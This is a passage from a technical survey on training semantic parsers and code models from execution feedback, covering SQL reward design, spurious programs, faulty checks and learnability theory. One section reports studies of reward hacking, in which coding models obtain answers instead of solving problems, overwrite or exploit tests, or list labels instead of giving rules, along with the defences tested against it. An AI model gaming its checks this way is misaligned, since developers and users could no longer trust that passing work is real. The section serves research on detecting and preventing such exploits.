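The query returns Lou Thesz, Ric Flair and Harley Race, but misses Dan Severn, who had exactly two reigns. To find the fault, the computer rebuilds the query one clause at a time, in the order SQL applies them. FROM supplies all six rows, WHERE removes some of them, and SELECT keeps only the names. The final result is missing rows that are in the gold result, and WHERE is the clause that removes rows, so the method marks it as faulty.

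A query that fails to run has no result to compare, so the method uses the error message. In one example, the message names a column in ORDER BY, the clause that sorts the rows, but the mistake is in an earlier clause, which joined a table that lacks that column. The method therefore starts from the column in the message and traces it back through the clauses that define or use it.

| Outcome | Reward for clauses marked faulty | Reward for other clauses |
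|---|---|---|
| Right result | none marked | +1.5 |
| Wrong result | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Query fails to run | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Lee and colleagues do not compare several samples, so the sizes of these rewards matter in a way they do not under GRPO. The matching rule can miss mistakes, however. A condition that is too loose leaves extra rows in the result, but adding a WHERE clause never creates rows, so the rule alone would not identify that clause as the source of the error.

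With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the method reached 71.3% on BIRD. The best earlier system of that size trained by reinforcement learning reached 68.9%, and SQL-R1, which used the same 5,000 questions for reinforcement learning, reached 66.6%. The comparison is encouraging but not controlled, because Lee and colleagues took most of the other scores from the original papers, and those systems differ in more than their rewards.

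In *SERL-SQL*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a model that can run a query, read the result or error, and revise the query before submitting a final one. The model can therefore use the response to choose its next action, as in the Windows experiments of Branavan and colleagues. The whole sequence of attempts still gets only one reward: +1 if the final query is right, 0 if it is wrong, and −1 if the sequence breaks the required format.

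To find out which actions deserve the credit, the method uses a "teacher", a recent copy of the same model that also receives the response to each query. The teacher only calculates how likely each token in the query is, given that response. Suppose the model gave a column name a probability of 0.4, and the teacher, given the error message, assigns it 0.2. The column name then gets up to twice the usual penalty if the whole sequence failed, or as little as half the usual credit if it eventually succeeded. These adjustments are capped and apply only to the tokens of queries and other actions, not to the reasoning in between.

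The reward still determines whether the update raises or lowers a token's probability, so an error by the teacher can make an update too large or too small but cannot reverse it. The adjustments also fade as training goes on, and the finished model works without the teacher.

When Liu and colleagues removed the feedback to the teacher, accuracy on BIRD fell from 74.95% to 71.94%. Removing a separate step that first selects the relevant tables and columns lowered accuracy much more, to 66.42%. Most of the system's lead over simpler ones may therefore come from giving the model a better description of the database.

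*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* describes two related systems. SQL-Trail lets the model query the database several times and adds a small reward for using no more turns than necessary. Training with a single attempt per question stopped improving early, while training with several turns continued to help. TRUST-SQL starts without any description of the database, so the model must explore it first. Under ordinary GRPO, a mistake in the final query would also penalize good exploration. TRUST-SQL gives the two phases separate rewards, which improved results by 9.9% in relative terms. The exploration reward compares the tables and columns the model selected with those in the gold query, so the finer credit comes from annotation rather than the environment's response.

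These methods use the text of a response in different ways. EXPO-SQL turns an error message into rewards by fixed rules, SQL-Trail lets the model read the message and try again, and SERL-SQL also shows it to the teacher. Fixed rules are easy to inspect but must be written for each language and database engine. A model can read any message, including the output of a failed unit test, but it may misidentify the part of the program that caused the failure.

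### Use by AI companies

In their own papers, companies report training both specialized and general models with execution rewards. Snowflake trained the Arctic models this way, and most of the team behind *CogniSQL-R1-Zero*, including Gajjar, worked at Dell. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* reports that Databricks used the same approach and reached 73.56% on BIRD's test set with a single query per question and no training data from outside BIRD.

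*DeepSeek-R1* describes in detail how DeepSeek trained a general-purpose model with rewards based on rules and test cases for mathematics, code and logic. DeepSeek chose these rewards because a model could learn to exploit neural networks trained to judge its outputs during long training. R1-Zero, which was trained with only the rule-based rewards, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek therefore added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a further round of supervised training, and a second stage of reinforcement learning.

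That last stage kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, which a compiler cannot check. DeepSeek used these reward models only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on their scores could lead the language model to exploit them.

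## Wrong programs that return the right answer

A parser that learns from answers can get the right answer for the wrong reason. New Mexico is the largest state that borders Texas, but it is also the least densely populated of them. It has about 17 people per square mile, compared with 59 in both Arkansas and Oklahoma and 106 in Louisiana. A program that looks for the lowest density, which one could write as

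`least_dense(state(next_to(const(texas))))`

therefore returns New Mexico and earns the same +1 as the correct program. Researchers call such a program spurious. If the parser trains on it, it learns to read "largest" as "least densely populated".

The same question about Oklahoma would expose the mistake, because its largest neighbour is Texas and its least densely populated is New Mexico, but asking about North Dakota would not, because Montana is both its largest and its least densely populated neighbour. The harm a spurious program does therefore depends partly on whether other training questions contradict it.

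### Thousands of wrong programs for each example

Guu and colleagues counted spurious programs in SCONE, a dataset of instructions for changing a small scene. In one of its three domains, also called Scene, people in coloured shirts and hats stand in numbered positions. The other two, Alchemy and Tangrams, involve beakers of coloured liquid and rows of shapes. The learner sees the instructions, the scene at the start and the scene at the end, but no program. One instruction moves a man with a yellow hat to the left of a woman dressed in blue. The correct program is

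`move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))`

In this example, the man also wears a red shirt and ends up in position 1, so `move(hasShirt(red), 1)` produces the same final scene. On average, at least 1,600 programs per example reached the right final state, and almost none of them matched the instructions. There are so many because a program can pick out a person by shirt, hat or position, and the possible combinations multiply over a series of instructions.

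The search tends to find short programs first, and many short programs are spurious. Suppose an untrained parser chooses among ten equally likely symbols at every step. The spurious program above has four symbols and the correct one has six, so their probabilities are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The parser is therefore 100 times as likely to produce the spurious one.

Training then makes the imbalance worse. Expected reward and marginal likelihood both weight each successful program by its current probability, so a program that is 100 times as likely as the correct one gets about 99% of the update. The next search follows the new probabilities and is even less likely to find the correct program. If the correct program drops out of the beam, it gets no update.

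Other examples can correct this. When many instructions mention a yellow hat, the correct programs all contain `hasHat(yellow)`, while the spurious ones have little in common. Guu and colleagues point out that the updates from spurious programs may therefore cancel out, while those from correct programs add up.

This fails when one shortcut works on every example. In Scene, a program can always identify people by their positions. After training with ordinary beam search, the parser gave 88.7% of its probability on one training example to a program that moves person 2 to position 2, although the instruction described the people only by their shirts and hats. On test examples, the parser referred to people only by position. During training, programs can be checked against the stored final scene to find which position numbers work, but a new instruction about shirts and hats doesn't contain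 those numbers.

### Wider search and more even updates

Guu and colleagues changed both the search and the update. Their randomized beam search usually keeps the most likely partial programs, but for each place in the beam there is a small chance that it picks one at random, so it sometimes keeps unlikely programs.

Their new update reduces the advantage of programs that are already likely. It raises each successful program's share of the update to a power β, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If one program is 100 times as likely as another, the shares are:

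| β | Share of the likelier program | Share of the other program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary likelihood) | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

They measured how often the parser reached the right final state after five instructions:

| Training method | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search, 32 candidates | 23.2% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary beam search, 128 candidates | 46.4% | 28.6% | 13.9% |
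| Randomized beam search, 32 candidates | 48.3% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
| Randomized beam search with β = 0 | 46.3% | 23.5% | 42.4% |

A random search with 32 candidates outperformed an ordinary search with 128 in all three domains. The even updates raised the score by nine points in Scene but lowered it by eleven in Tangrams. With β = 0, every spurious program the search finds gets as much weight as a correct one. Guu and colleagues suggest that a low β helps early in training, when the parser's probabilities are unreliable, and hurts later.

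Randomness widens the search but does not direct it towards correct programs. Misra, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*, guided the search with a list of 40 word pairs, such as "most" and the program symbol `Max`. They also favoured programs that reuse words from the question. In a sample of 100 training questions about tables, the parser's top program was spurious in 53 cases without this guidance and 23 with it. The guidance raised test accuracy from 43.7% to 49.7% with their best learning rule, but only from 31.0% to 32.3% with marginal likelihood.

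When Misra and colleagues built the word list into the finished parser instead of using it only to guide the search, accuracy on their development questions fell from 44.1% to 37.1%. They suspect that such a strong preference for the listed words makes the parser generalize less well.

### Checking a program on altered data

A more direct test is to change the data and run the program again, as *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) did for WikiTableQuestions. One of its examples is a table of an athlete's results with the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The answer is Thailand. A correct program finds the last row with a first place and returns its venue. One spurious program picks the first-place row with the longest time. Another subtracts one from the last year in the table, 2008, and returns the venue for 2007.

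Pasupat and Liang made altered tables by redrawing the cells within each column. On one of these, the correct answer is China, but the program that looks for the longest time returns Germany, which shows that it is wrong. The program that subtracts a year is also wrong, but it returns China on this table, so detecting the error takes a second altered table.

The altered tables come without answers, so people have to supply them. To keep this affordable, the computer found every program up to a certain size that returned the expected answer on the original table, an average of about 25,000 per question. It ran these programs on 30 altered tables and grouped the ones whose answers matched on all 30. It then chose the five tables whose answers would best separate the groups, and crowd workers answered the question for only those five.

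The workers' answers ruled out every program for 11.3% of the questions and the correct programs for 9%, because some workers made mistakes and some read the question differently on an altered table. For the remaining questions, the answers ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs. Letting a program disagree with the workers on one table reduced the share of questions left with no program to 3%, but it also reduced the share of spurious programs ruled out to 78%.

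This is a good result for five extra answers per question, none of which requires knowing how to program. But it comes from 177 questions, and Pasupat and Liang did not train a parser on the programs that survived. With 25,000 initial candidates, many spurious programs could remain even after a cut of 92.1%.

Some datasets already include several responses for each sentence. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik et al., 2017) uses statements about pictures, such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall." Each response is either true or false, so a random program has about an even chance of being right about one picture. But each statement comes with four pictures. If a program must be right about all four, and its chances are even and independent for each, the probability of passing by luck falls from 1/2 to 1/16.

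When Goldman and colleagues rewarded programs for being right about a single picture, the parser reached 58.2% accuracy on the development set, barely better than always answering "true", which gets 55.3%. When they used all four pictures, their full system reached 85.7%.

The stricter check was necessary but not enough. A parser trained from scratch with the methods of Guu and colleagues reached only 53.2%. The full system also used 106 sentence patterns for which the researchers had written programs. Substituting colours, shapes and numbers into these patterns automatically produced about 6,000 training pairs. During later training on responses, the system shared successful programs among sentences with the same pattern. Its accuracy therefore came partly from full supervision, although this required people to write only 106 programs.

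### Comparing related sentences

Sentences that share a phrase can also provide evidence about each other. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, used the same picture dataset, where one sentence is "There is a yellow object above a black object" and another is "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object." The shared phrase should produce the same piece of program in both. A spurious program for the first sentence might ignore the black object, but it would probably differ from the programs that work for the second.

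Gupta and colleagues therefore added a reward for agreement between the programs for two sentences that share a phrase. They used the parser's attention weights, which show how much it relies on each word when it produces a symbol, to identify the part of each program that belongs to the shared phrase. The reward is higher when those parts contain the same symbols. They applied it to 1,579 pairs of sentences.

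They also found that the existing program language sometimes made agreement impossible. It had special functions for common combinations, so the correct programs for two sentences beginning "There is a tower" could start with different symbols, `boxExists` and `objExists`. They replaced these functions with a general one for selecting boxes, so a phrase can have the same translation in different sentences.

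| System | Sentences with right responses for all four pictures |
|---|---|
| Earlier parser | 61.3% |
| With the new program language | 69.6% |
| With the new language and the agreement reward | 71.0% |

More than eight of the nearly ten points came from redesigning the language. The new language probably helps for the reason Guu and colleagues gave, which is that updates from correct programs add up only if those programs translate a phrase the same way. Designers of program languages for response-driven learning usually want short programs that are easy to find. This result suggests that programs that translate phrases consistently can be worth a longer search.

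### Errors that leave the response unchanged

Altered data can expose an error only if the error changes the response on some data. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies errors in SQL queries that leave the response unchanged. Suppose the question is "How many female students are enrolled?" and the correct query reads only the students table, but a model's query also joins the enrolments and courses tables unnecessarily. If both queries return the same number, both earn full reward.

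They measure how well a reward R detects a type of error e by comparing averages:

`sensitivity(R, e) = | average R for queries with e − average R for queries without e |`

If queries with unnecessary joins pass 60% of the time and other queries pass 70% of the time, the sensitivity is 0.1. If both groups pass equally often, the sensitivity is zero. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues prove that, in that case, policy gradient training has no systematic tendency to remove the error.

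The average reward over all queries is a weighted average of the two groups' averages, so if the groups have the same average, the overall average is the same too. Policy gradient methods commonly subtract the overall average from each reward, which leaves both groups with an average of zero. On average, training therefore reinforces queries without the error no more than queries with it.

The error can still become more or less common by chance. It can also become rarer if it tends to occur with errors that do change the response, because the queries that contain it would then have a lower average reward and the sensitivity would no longer be zero.

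To test the theorem, Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues simulated GRPO with a model that has only two adjustable numbers: the probability of an error in a query's conditions, which starts at 30%, and the probability of a join error, which starts at 20%. Errors in the conditions changed the response 90% of the time, but join errors never did. After 2,000 training steps, errors in the conditions had fallen to 0.4%, while join errors were still at 20%.

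This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the simulation makes the two errors independent. A second version of the simulation is more informative about how quickly join errors decline. When 30% of join errors changed the response, their rate fell to 5.4% after 500 steps. With a reward that also penalized detected errors, it fell to 2.1%, or to 3.3% when the detectors made frequent mistakes.

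The other evidence is published error counts for four text-to-SQL systems. A detection tool flagged inefficient joins in 5.1% to 11.9% of their queries, and more than half of one system's flagged queries returned the right result. Such errors are therefore fairly common. But none of the four systems was trained with reinforcement learning, and Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues did not train a language model, so they have not shown how many of these errors survive real training.

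Some of these errors are also more serious than others. In the example about students, a student with two enrolments would appear twice in the joined table, so a simple count would be too high. This query is spurious in the same way as the density query for Texas, and a different database would expose it. A query with an unnecessary subquery that doesn't change its meaning would return the right result on any database. It may be slower or harder to read, but only a check of the query itself could penalize it.

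### Models that learn to satisfy the check

A large language model that writes and runs code has many more ways to pass a check than a parser limited to database queries. It may write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, find an existing copy of the answer, or interfere with the check itself. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) tested frontier coding models on hard problems they had not seen before. It reports that nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems, even though the researchers had secured the environment against this. The researchers attribute this to a habit learned during reinforcement learning in environments where the answer was available. That is plausible, but the study examined finished models, so it could not observe when the habit formed. It also left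 out OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models.

How often models exploit faulty checks depends heavily on the model and the task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such checks. In one, which used scripts to grade how models use software tools, the share of exploits ranged from 0% to 22.3% across 13 frontier models. In another, models had to infer a logical rule from examples, but the check tested only whether they labelled the examples correctly. One model listed the labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. This variation is consistent with the finding that nearly every coding model tries to exploit checks, since a model can try on some problems and solve most of the others properly.

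Reward hacking can spread beyond the task where a model learned it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a small environment that made cheating possible, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems. A solution counted as cheating only if it passed the visible tests and further examination confirmed that it had exploited them, because an honest solution can also pass some tests and fail others. Cheating increased in all the models after training, and in the worst case it accounted for 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

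Models can also learn to cheat from another model's solutions. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models were first trained on another model's worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Filtering out the solutions that did not actually solve the task prevented this.

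Securing the environment is the most clearly successful countermeasure in the review. In one study, it reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task success rate. Detecting exploits is harder. One detector improved when it could compare ten attempts at once, but it still missed most or all of the subtler cases.

Another method detects a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies shortcuts, and gives less credit to attempts that show it. In an environment where a small model could overwrite the check, this reduced cheating from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts, but the model's real success rate rose only from 1.2% to 12.0%. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against such exploits during reinforcement learning, and each covered one task or a few models.

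### How much error training can tolerate

Checks also make mistakes that no model is trying to exploit. A rule that compares mathematical answers may reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2", and a small set of unit tests may accept faulty code. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarize both kinds of mistake in one number:

`J = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted`

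A perfect check has J = 1, and one that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has J = 0. Apart from the sign, J is the sensitivity measure from *Reward Blindness* applied to all wrong outputs together. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule for checking mathematical answers rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model used as the check rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50.

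Rad and colleagues analyse a simplified version of GRPO in which p is the probability of a wrong output:

`rate of change of p = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²`

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the effect of training depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong outputs become rarer, however noisy the check is. If J is zero, nothing improves, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse.

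By this analysis, random mistakes slow training but don't lower the final accuracy. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with deliberately unreliable verdicts, the model improved when J was above zero and got worse when J was below zero. But real training has a limited budget, so slower learning can mean a worse final model. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy in these experiments was 20.8% with a clean check. With J = 0.3, it was 16.0% when most mistakes were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances.

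Some models have tolerated much more noise. In another experiment in the review, researchers reversed the verdicts for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with accurate verdicts. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed only 30%. The Qwen result may also overstate how much noise the model tolerates, because a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from random rewards, and there is evidence that it had seen many of the problems before.

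Mistakes that follow a pattern can do far more damage, because a model can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers using deliberately faulty checks. One check accepted any output that contained "Certainly", and another accepted any that contained "python".

Under the first fault, the model began its outputs with "Certainly!" and then usually worked through the sum properly. Once every output passed, the verdicts no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy stopped at 64.3% (Gupta and Joshi). Under the second fault, the model learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6% (Gupta and Joshi). With an accurate check, the model reached 85.6%.

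Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the accepted pattern appears before training and whether outputs that contain it tend to be better or worse than average. When a pattern usually goes with wrong answers, training on it causes collapse if it is common, but if it is rare, it tends to disappear before it does any harm.

A check's initial error rate can be misleading. One check accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy levelled off. A stricter version accepted only near misses on one side, either too high or too low. It made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

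Wrong rejections were easier to overcome, even when they were very common. When a check rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though it may still be of little use to someone who wants answers in English.

Using an accurate check at every tenth training step was enough to overcome most of the harm from faults that limited learning without causing collapse. Preventing collapse required an accurate check at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the pattern that the faulty check accepted, but it learned to combine that pattern with correct arithmetic.

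Real unit tests have persistent faults too, since a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi compared training on a set of Python problems using the original tests, about three per problem, with training using roughly a hundred generated tests per problem. They report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.2 points. Wrongly accepted programs also did not become more common over 800 steps.

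This is probably because a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem rarely helps with another, so the model had no general shortcut to learn. The faults were also concentrated in a few sets of tests. Sampling 16 solutions per problem before training was enough to predict which tests would accept wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst sets removed about half of these false acceptances.

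## When a response is enough to recover the hidden answer

Adding questions or tests exposes many wrong programs, but some errors never change a response, so no amount of data will reveal them. Learning theory can identify some of these errors in advance. In its standard example, which is simpler than semantic parsing, a classifier must learn to read handwritten digits when given only the sum of the two digits in each pair of images. The digits correspond to the hidden program, addition to the database engine, and the sum to the response.

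If two digit images sum to 2, the digits could be (2,0), (1,1) or (0,2), so the sum alone doesn't identify the digit in either image. But a sum of 0 can only come from two zeros, so the learner can use those pairs to learn what a zero looks like. If it then recognizes a zero in a pair that sums to 2, the other image must be a 2.

### Which responses identify the labels

*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) shows when this kind of inference is guaranteed to succeed. In its basic setting, each training example contains M independent images, one classifier processes them all, and a known rule combines their hidden labels into a response. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth wanted a guarantee that holds for every possible mix of images, given enough examples and a limited set of candidate classifiers that includes a perfect one.

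Such a guarantee exists exactly when repeating one label in all M positions gives a different response for each label:

`rule(a, a, …, a) ≠ rule(b, b, …, b) whenever a ≠ b`

To see why this is necessary, suppose every image in the data is a 7. All the responses then equal rule(7, 7). If rule(1, 1) has the same value, a classifier that labels every 7 as a 1 never produces a wrong response.

The condition is also sufficient. Because the images are independent, any kind of image in the data will sometimes fill all M positions of an example. A classifier that sometimes misreads a 7 as a 1 will therefore sometimes make that mistake in every position at once, and the condition ensures that the response is then wrong.

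| Rule for two labels | Responses when the labels match | Guarantee? | Does changing one label always change the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of digits | 0, 2, 4, …, 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Product of digits | 0, 1, 4, …, 81 | Yes | No (0 × 3 = 0 × 5) |
| Exclusive-or of bits | 0 and 0 | No | Yes |
| "And" of bits | 0 and 1 | Yes | No |

Exclusive-or is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. A classifier that mistakes every image of a 0 for a 1 and every image of a 1 for a 0 still gets every response right, because flipping both bits never changes whether they match.

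Small changes to a task can remove the guarantee. Suppose the learner also has to recognize whether a symbol between two digits means plus or times. If every digit is a 2, the result is 4 either way. Wang and colleagues show that the guarantee returns if the digits are limited to 3 through 9.

Using a separate classifier for each position causes another problem. If every left-hand image is a 1 and every right-hand image is a 7, the classifiers could read them as 7 and 1 and still get the sum right. The theorem for several classifiers therefore has to assume that none of the candidates is wrong all the time.

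### Hidden and visible errors

Even when the guarantee holds, few wrong responses don't always mean few wrong labels. Let the visible error be the share of responses that are wrong and the hidden error the share of images that the classifier misreads. As the visible error approaches zero, Wang and colleagues prove that

`hidden error ≤ constant × (visible error)^(1/M)`

The "and" rule, which gives 1 only if every bit is 1, shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose all the images are 0s and the classifier misreads 1% of them. The response is wrong only if the classifier misreads every image in the example. This happens once in 10,000 examples with two images, and once in 100 million with four.

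The learner may therefore need a great deal of data to notice its mistakes. For c possible labels and a target hidden error of ε, the number of examples in the guarantee grows roughly as

`c^(2M − 2) / ε^M`

With ten digits and a target of 1%, each additional image per response multiplies this figure by 10,000. This is an upper bound that holds for every rule meeting the condition and every mix of images, so many tasks need far less.

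A learner that sees only the sum of several digits can still learn to read each digit. Changing any one digit changes the sum, so a misreading goes undetected only if another cancels it, which is rare once errors are rare. The error rate on digits is then at most proportional to the error rate on sums, and the amount of data needed to reach error ε grows roughly as 1/ε, almost regardless of how many digits are in each sum.

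The experiments fit this result. When the learner knew how the digits were weighted in each sum, classifiers exceeded 98% accuracy even with ten digits per response. Wang and colleagues also tested a harder version in which the learner had to work out the weights, each between 1 and 5. The results below are for Scallop, a system that considers only the most probable label combinations, here the top four:

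| Digits per response | Accuracy with no labelled images | Accuracy after training first on 16 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 97% |
| 3 | 53% | 97% |
| 4 | 51% | 78% |

A classifier trained on those 16 images alone was only 58% accurate. The images probably helped by giving the learner a reasonable starting point, as the hand-set weights did for the 2010 parser.

Average accuracy can also hide problems with particular labels. Upreti and Belle (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Weak Supervision*, report that Tsamoura and colleagues later showed that the rule can make some labels much harder to learn than others, even when all are equally common. Multiplication illustrates how this can happen. When one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so the example provides no evidence about the other digit.

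### Noisy and partly unknown signals

In these examples, the labels fully determine the response. Many real signals are noisy, and the learner may not know exactly how they depend on the label. The earlier paper *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) analyses such signals using a concept called separation.

They give an example with three labels but only two signals:

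| True label | Probability of signal 1 | Probability of signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 10% |

One signal is not enough to determine which of the three labels an input has. But each input has a fixed label, and the learner can compare signals across many similar inputs. If inputs of a certain kind produce signal 1 about half the time, their label is B.

If the learner knows only roughly how likely each signal is, every label has a range of possible signal probabilities. Separation is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ranges of any two labels. This divergence measures how quickly data from one distribution would rule out another. The probabilities in the table are known exactly, and their separation is about 0.37, which is the divergence from A to B and from C to B.

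Learning is possible if the separation is above zero, and halving it doubles the bound on the error for a given amount of data. If it is zero, learning can be arbitrarily hard. (PABI, a later measure, estimates how much a given signal helps.)

Learning from noisy annotations works if annotators choose the right label more often than any other single label. With ten labels, it works even if annotators are right only 20% of the time, as long as they choose each wrong label less often than that. The learner doesn't need to know the error rates and can treat the annotations as if they were correct.

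The same theory applies to an unreliable check. If the learner knows how often the check accepts right and wrong outputs, any difference between the two rates provides separation. Even a check that accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones would be useful, because the learner could reverse its verdicts. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, such a check makes a model worse because GRPO treats the verdicts as correct.

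Combining two weak signals doesn't necessarily fill the gaps in each. Wang and colleagues consider data in which each input has a signal from one of two sources. If the learner knows of no relation between the sources, combining them can distinguish two labels only if at least one source can do so alone.

Knowing how the sources are related can help a learner recover the true labels. Suppose two annotators with unknown error rates choose between two labels. Neither annotator is enough alone, since either could be wrong more often than right. But if the learner knows that the first is more accurate by some margin, the labels become learnable, because the true label is the one that the first annotator chooses more often than the second does.

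The learner also has to track which source produced each signal. Suppose there are two possible labels, and one annotator is right 90% of the time and another only 10%. Each is informative, but pooling equal numbers of their answers without recording who gave them yields 50% for each label and destroys the information.

### Meeting every constraint with the wrong concepts

The exclusive-or classifier with 0 and 1 swapped is an example of a reasoning shortcut. The term comes from research on neurosymbolic systems, in which a neural network recognizes concepts in an input and a logical program computes an output from them. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) uses a definition from a 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues, in which a shortcut is a relabelling of the concepts that leaves the output unchanged:

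`program(relabel(concepts)) = program(concepts)`

For example, a driving system that must stop for both pedestrians and red lights could mistake each for the other and still stop whenever it should. The error would matter if someone reused the network to count pedestrians. A spurious program can be easier to expose because it may give a wrong answer on another input. Reading "largest" as "least densely populated" gives the right answer for Texas but not for Oklahoma, whereas a relabelling that satisfies the equation for all concepts gives the right response on every input.

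More data can't resolve this. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) proves that if two classifiers both have zero visible error, no learning method can tell which one is right. If the constraints leave only one possible reading, and the candidate classifiers are suitably restricted, a finite number of examples is enough:

`number of examples > (1/κ) × log(number of label combinations / ε)`

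Here κ is the probability of the rarest combination. When all 100 combinations of two digits are equally likely, about 920 pairs bring the error bound down to 1%. This result requires every combination to have some minimum chance of appearing, while the 2023 guarantee also covers data in which every image is a 7.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, developed an algorithm that checks in advance whether a task allows a shortcut, and another that adds constraints until only the intended reading remains. They proved that the check is coNP-complete, so no known method is efficient on every task. The same is true of finding the smallest set of constraints to add, which is NP-hard.

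Asking for a few labels may be less work. A single labelled bit rules out the swapped exclusive-or classifier. According to Takemura and colleagues, the number of labels needed in favourable cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible readings. If each label rules out half the remaining readings, ten labels are enough to choose among 1,024. In the worst case, someone has to label every ambiguous item.

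Another option is to spread probability evenly over the readings the data can't distinguish. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* lists methods that do this, for example by training several networks to disagree. Many neurosymbolic models instead treat concepts as independent and commit to one reading without any evidence for it. Spreading the probability doesn't recover the right concepts, but it shows where a label would be useful.

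### Judging outcomes or every step

Writing a program or solving a mathematics problem involves a series of choices. Outcome supervision gives one judgement on the result, while process supervision gives feedback on every step. Process supervision usually takes more work, because a person may have to read and judge each step.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcomes can be almost as informative as scores for each step. Under their assumptions, the extra data needed grows at most as a fixed power of the number of steps, H, rather than exponentially. The learner has a fixed collection of sequences, each with a total score, the sum of hidden step scores. It looks for step scores whose sums match the totals, much as the digit learner looks for labels that match the sums. Any learning method for process supervision can then use these estimated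 scores.

The data must also cover the steps that a good sequence would take. Suppose each step is a choice between two options, and the data come from choosing at random. The right option at any given step then appears in half of the sequences, but a particular sequence of 20 choices appears about once in a million. Jia and colleagues prove that covering the individual steps is enough, so the data need not contain many copies of the whole correct sequence.

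Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more precisely how much extra data outcome supervision requires. When the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, the number of sequences needed grows as H⁴ with outcome supervision and H³ with process supervision, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, the extra factor is 20.

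The same paper shows that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps if an outcome counts as a success only when every step succeeds. For example, a learner might have to find a hidden code of H yes-or-no choices from random guesses, each marked only as a success or a failure. Nearly every guess fails, and a failure reveals almost nothing about which choices were wrong. With 20 choices, the learner needs at least 262,144 guesses to bring its expected success rate within 12.5 percentage points of perfect, and with 40 choices it needs at least about 275 billion. If it were told whether each choice was right, one guess would reveal the whole code. The data cover the individual steps just as well as in the additive case, so the difference comes entirely from how the steps combine into an outcome.

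A right-or-wrong verdict on a program resembles the code more than the sum, because one wrong symbol usually makes the whole response wrong. The favourable theorem therefore doesn't directly explain why response-driven learning works. Semantic parsers avoid the worst case partly because their programs are short and many questions share the same words. What a parser learns from easy questions reduces how much it has to guess in harder ones.

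Learning from additive scores can still be difficult if the data do not cover the possible steps well. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own data. If some way of collecting data could cover all the relevant steps reasonably well, outcome supervision again needs only about H times as many attempts as process supervision. But the paper also constructs a two-step problem where process supervision needs about d²/ε² attempts, where d is the number of features that determine the rewards, and outcome supervision needs exponentially many in d. The rewards have a simple form that a learner can use when it sees each reward separately, but their sum hides that form.

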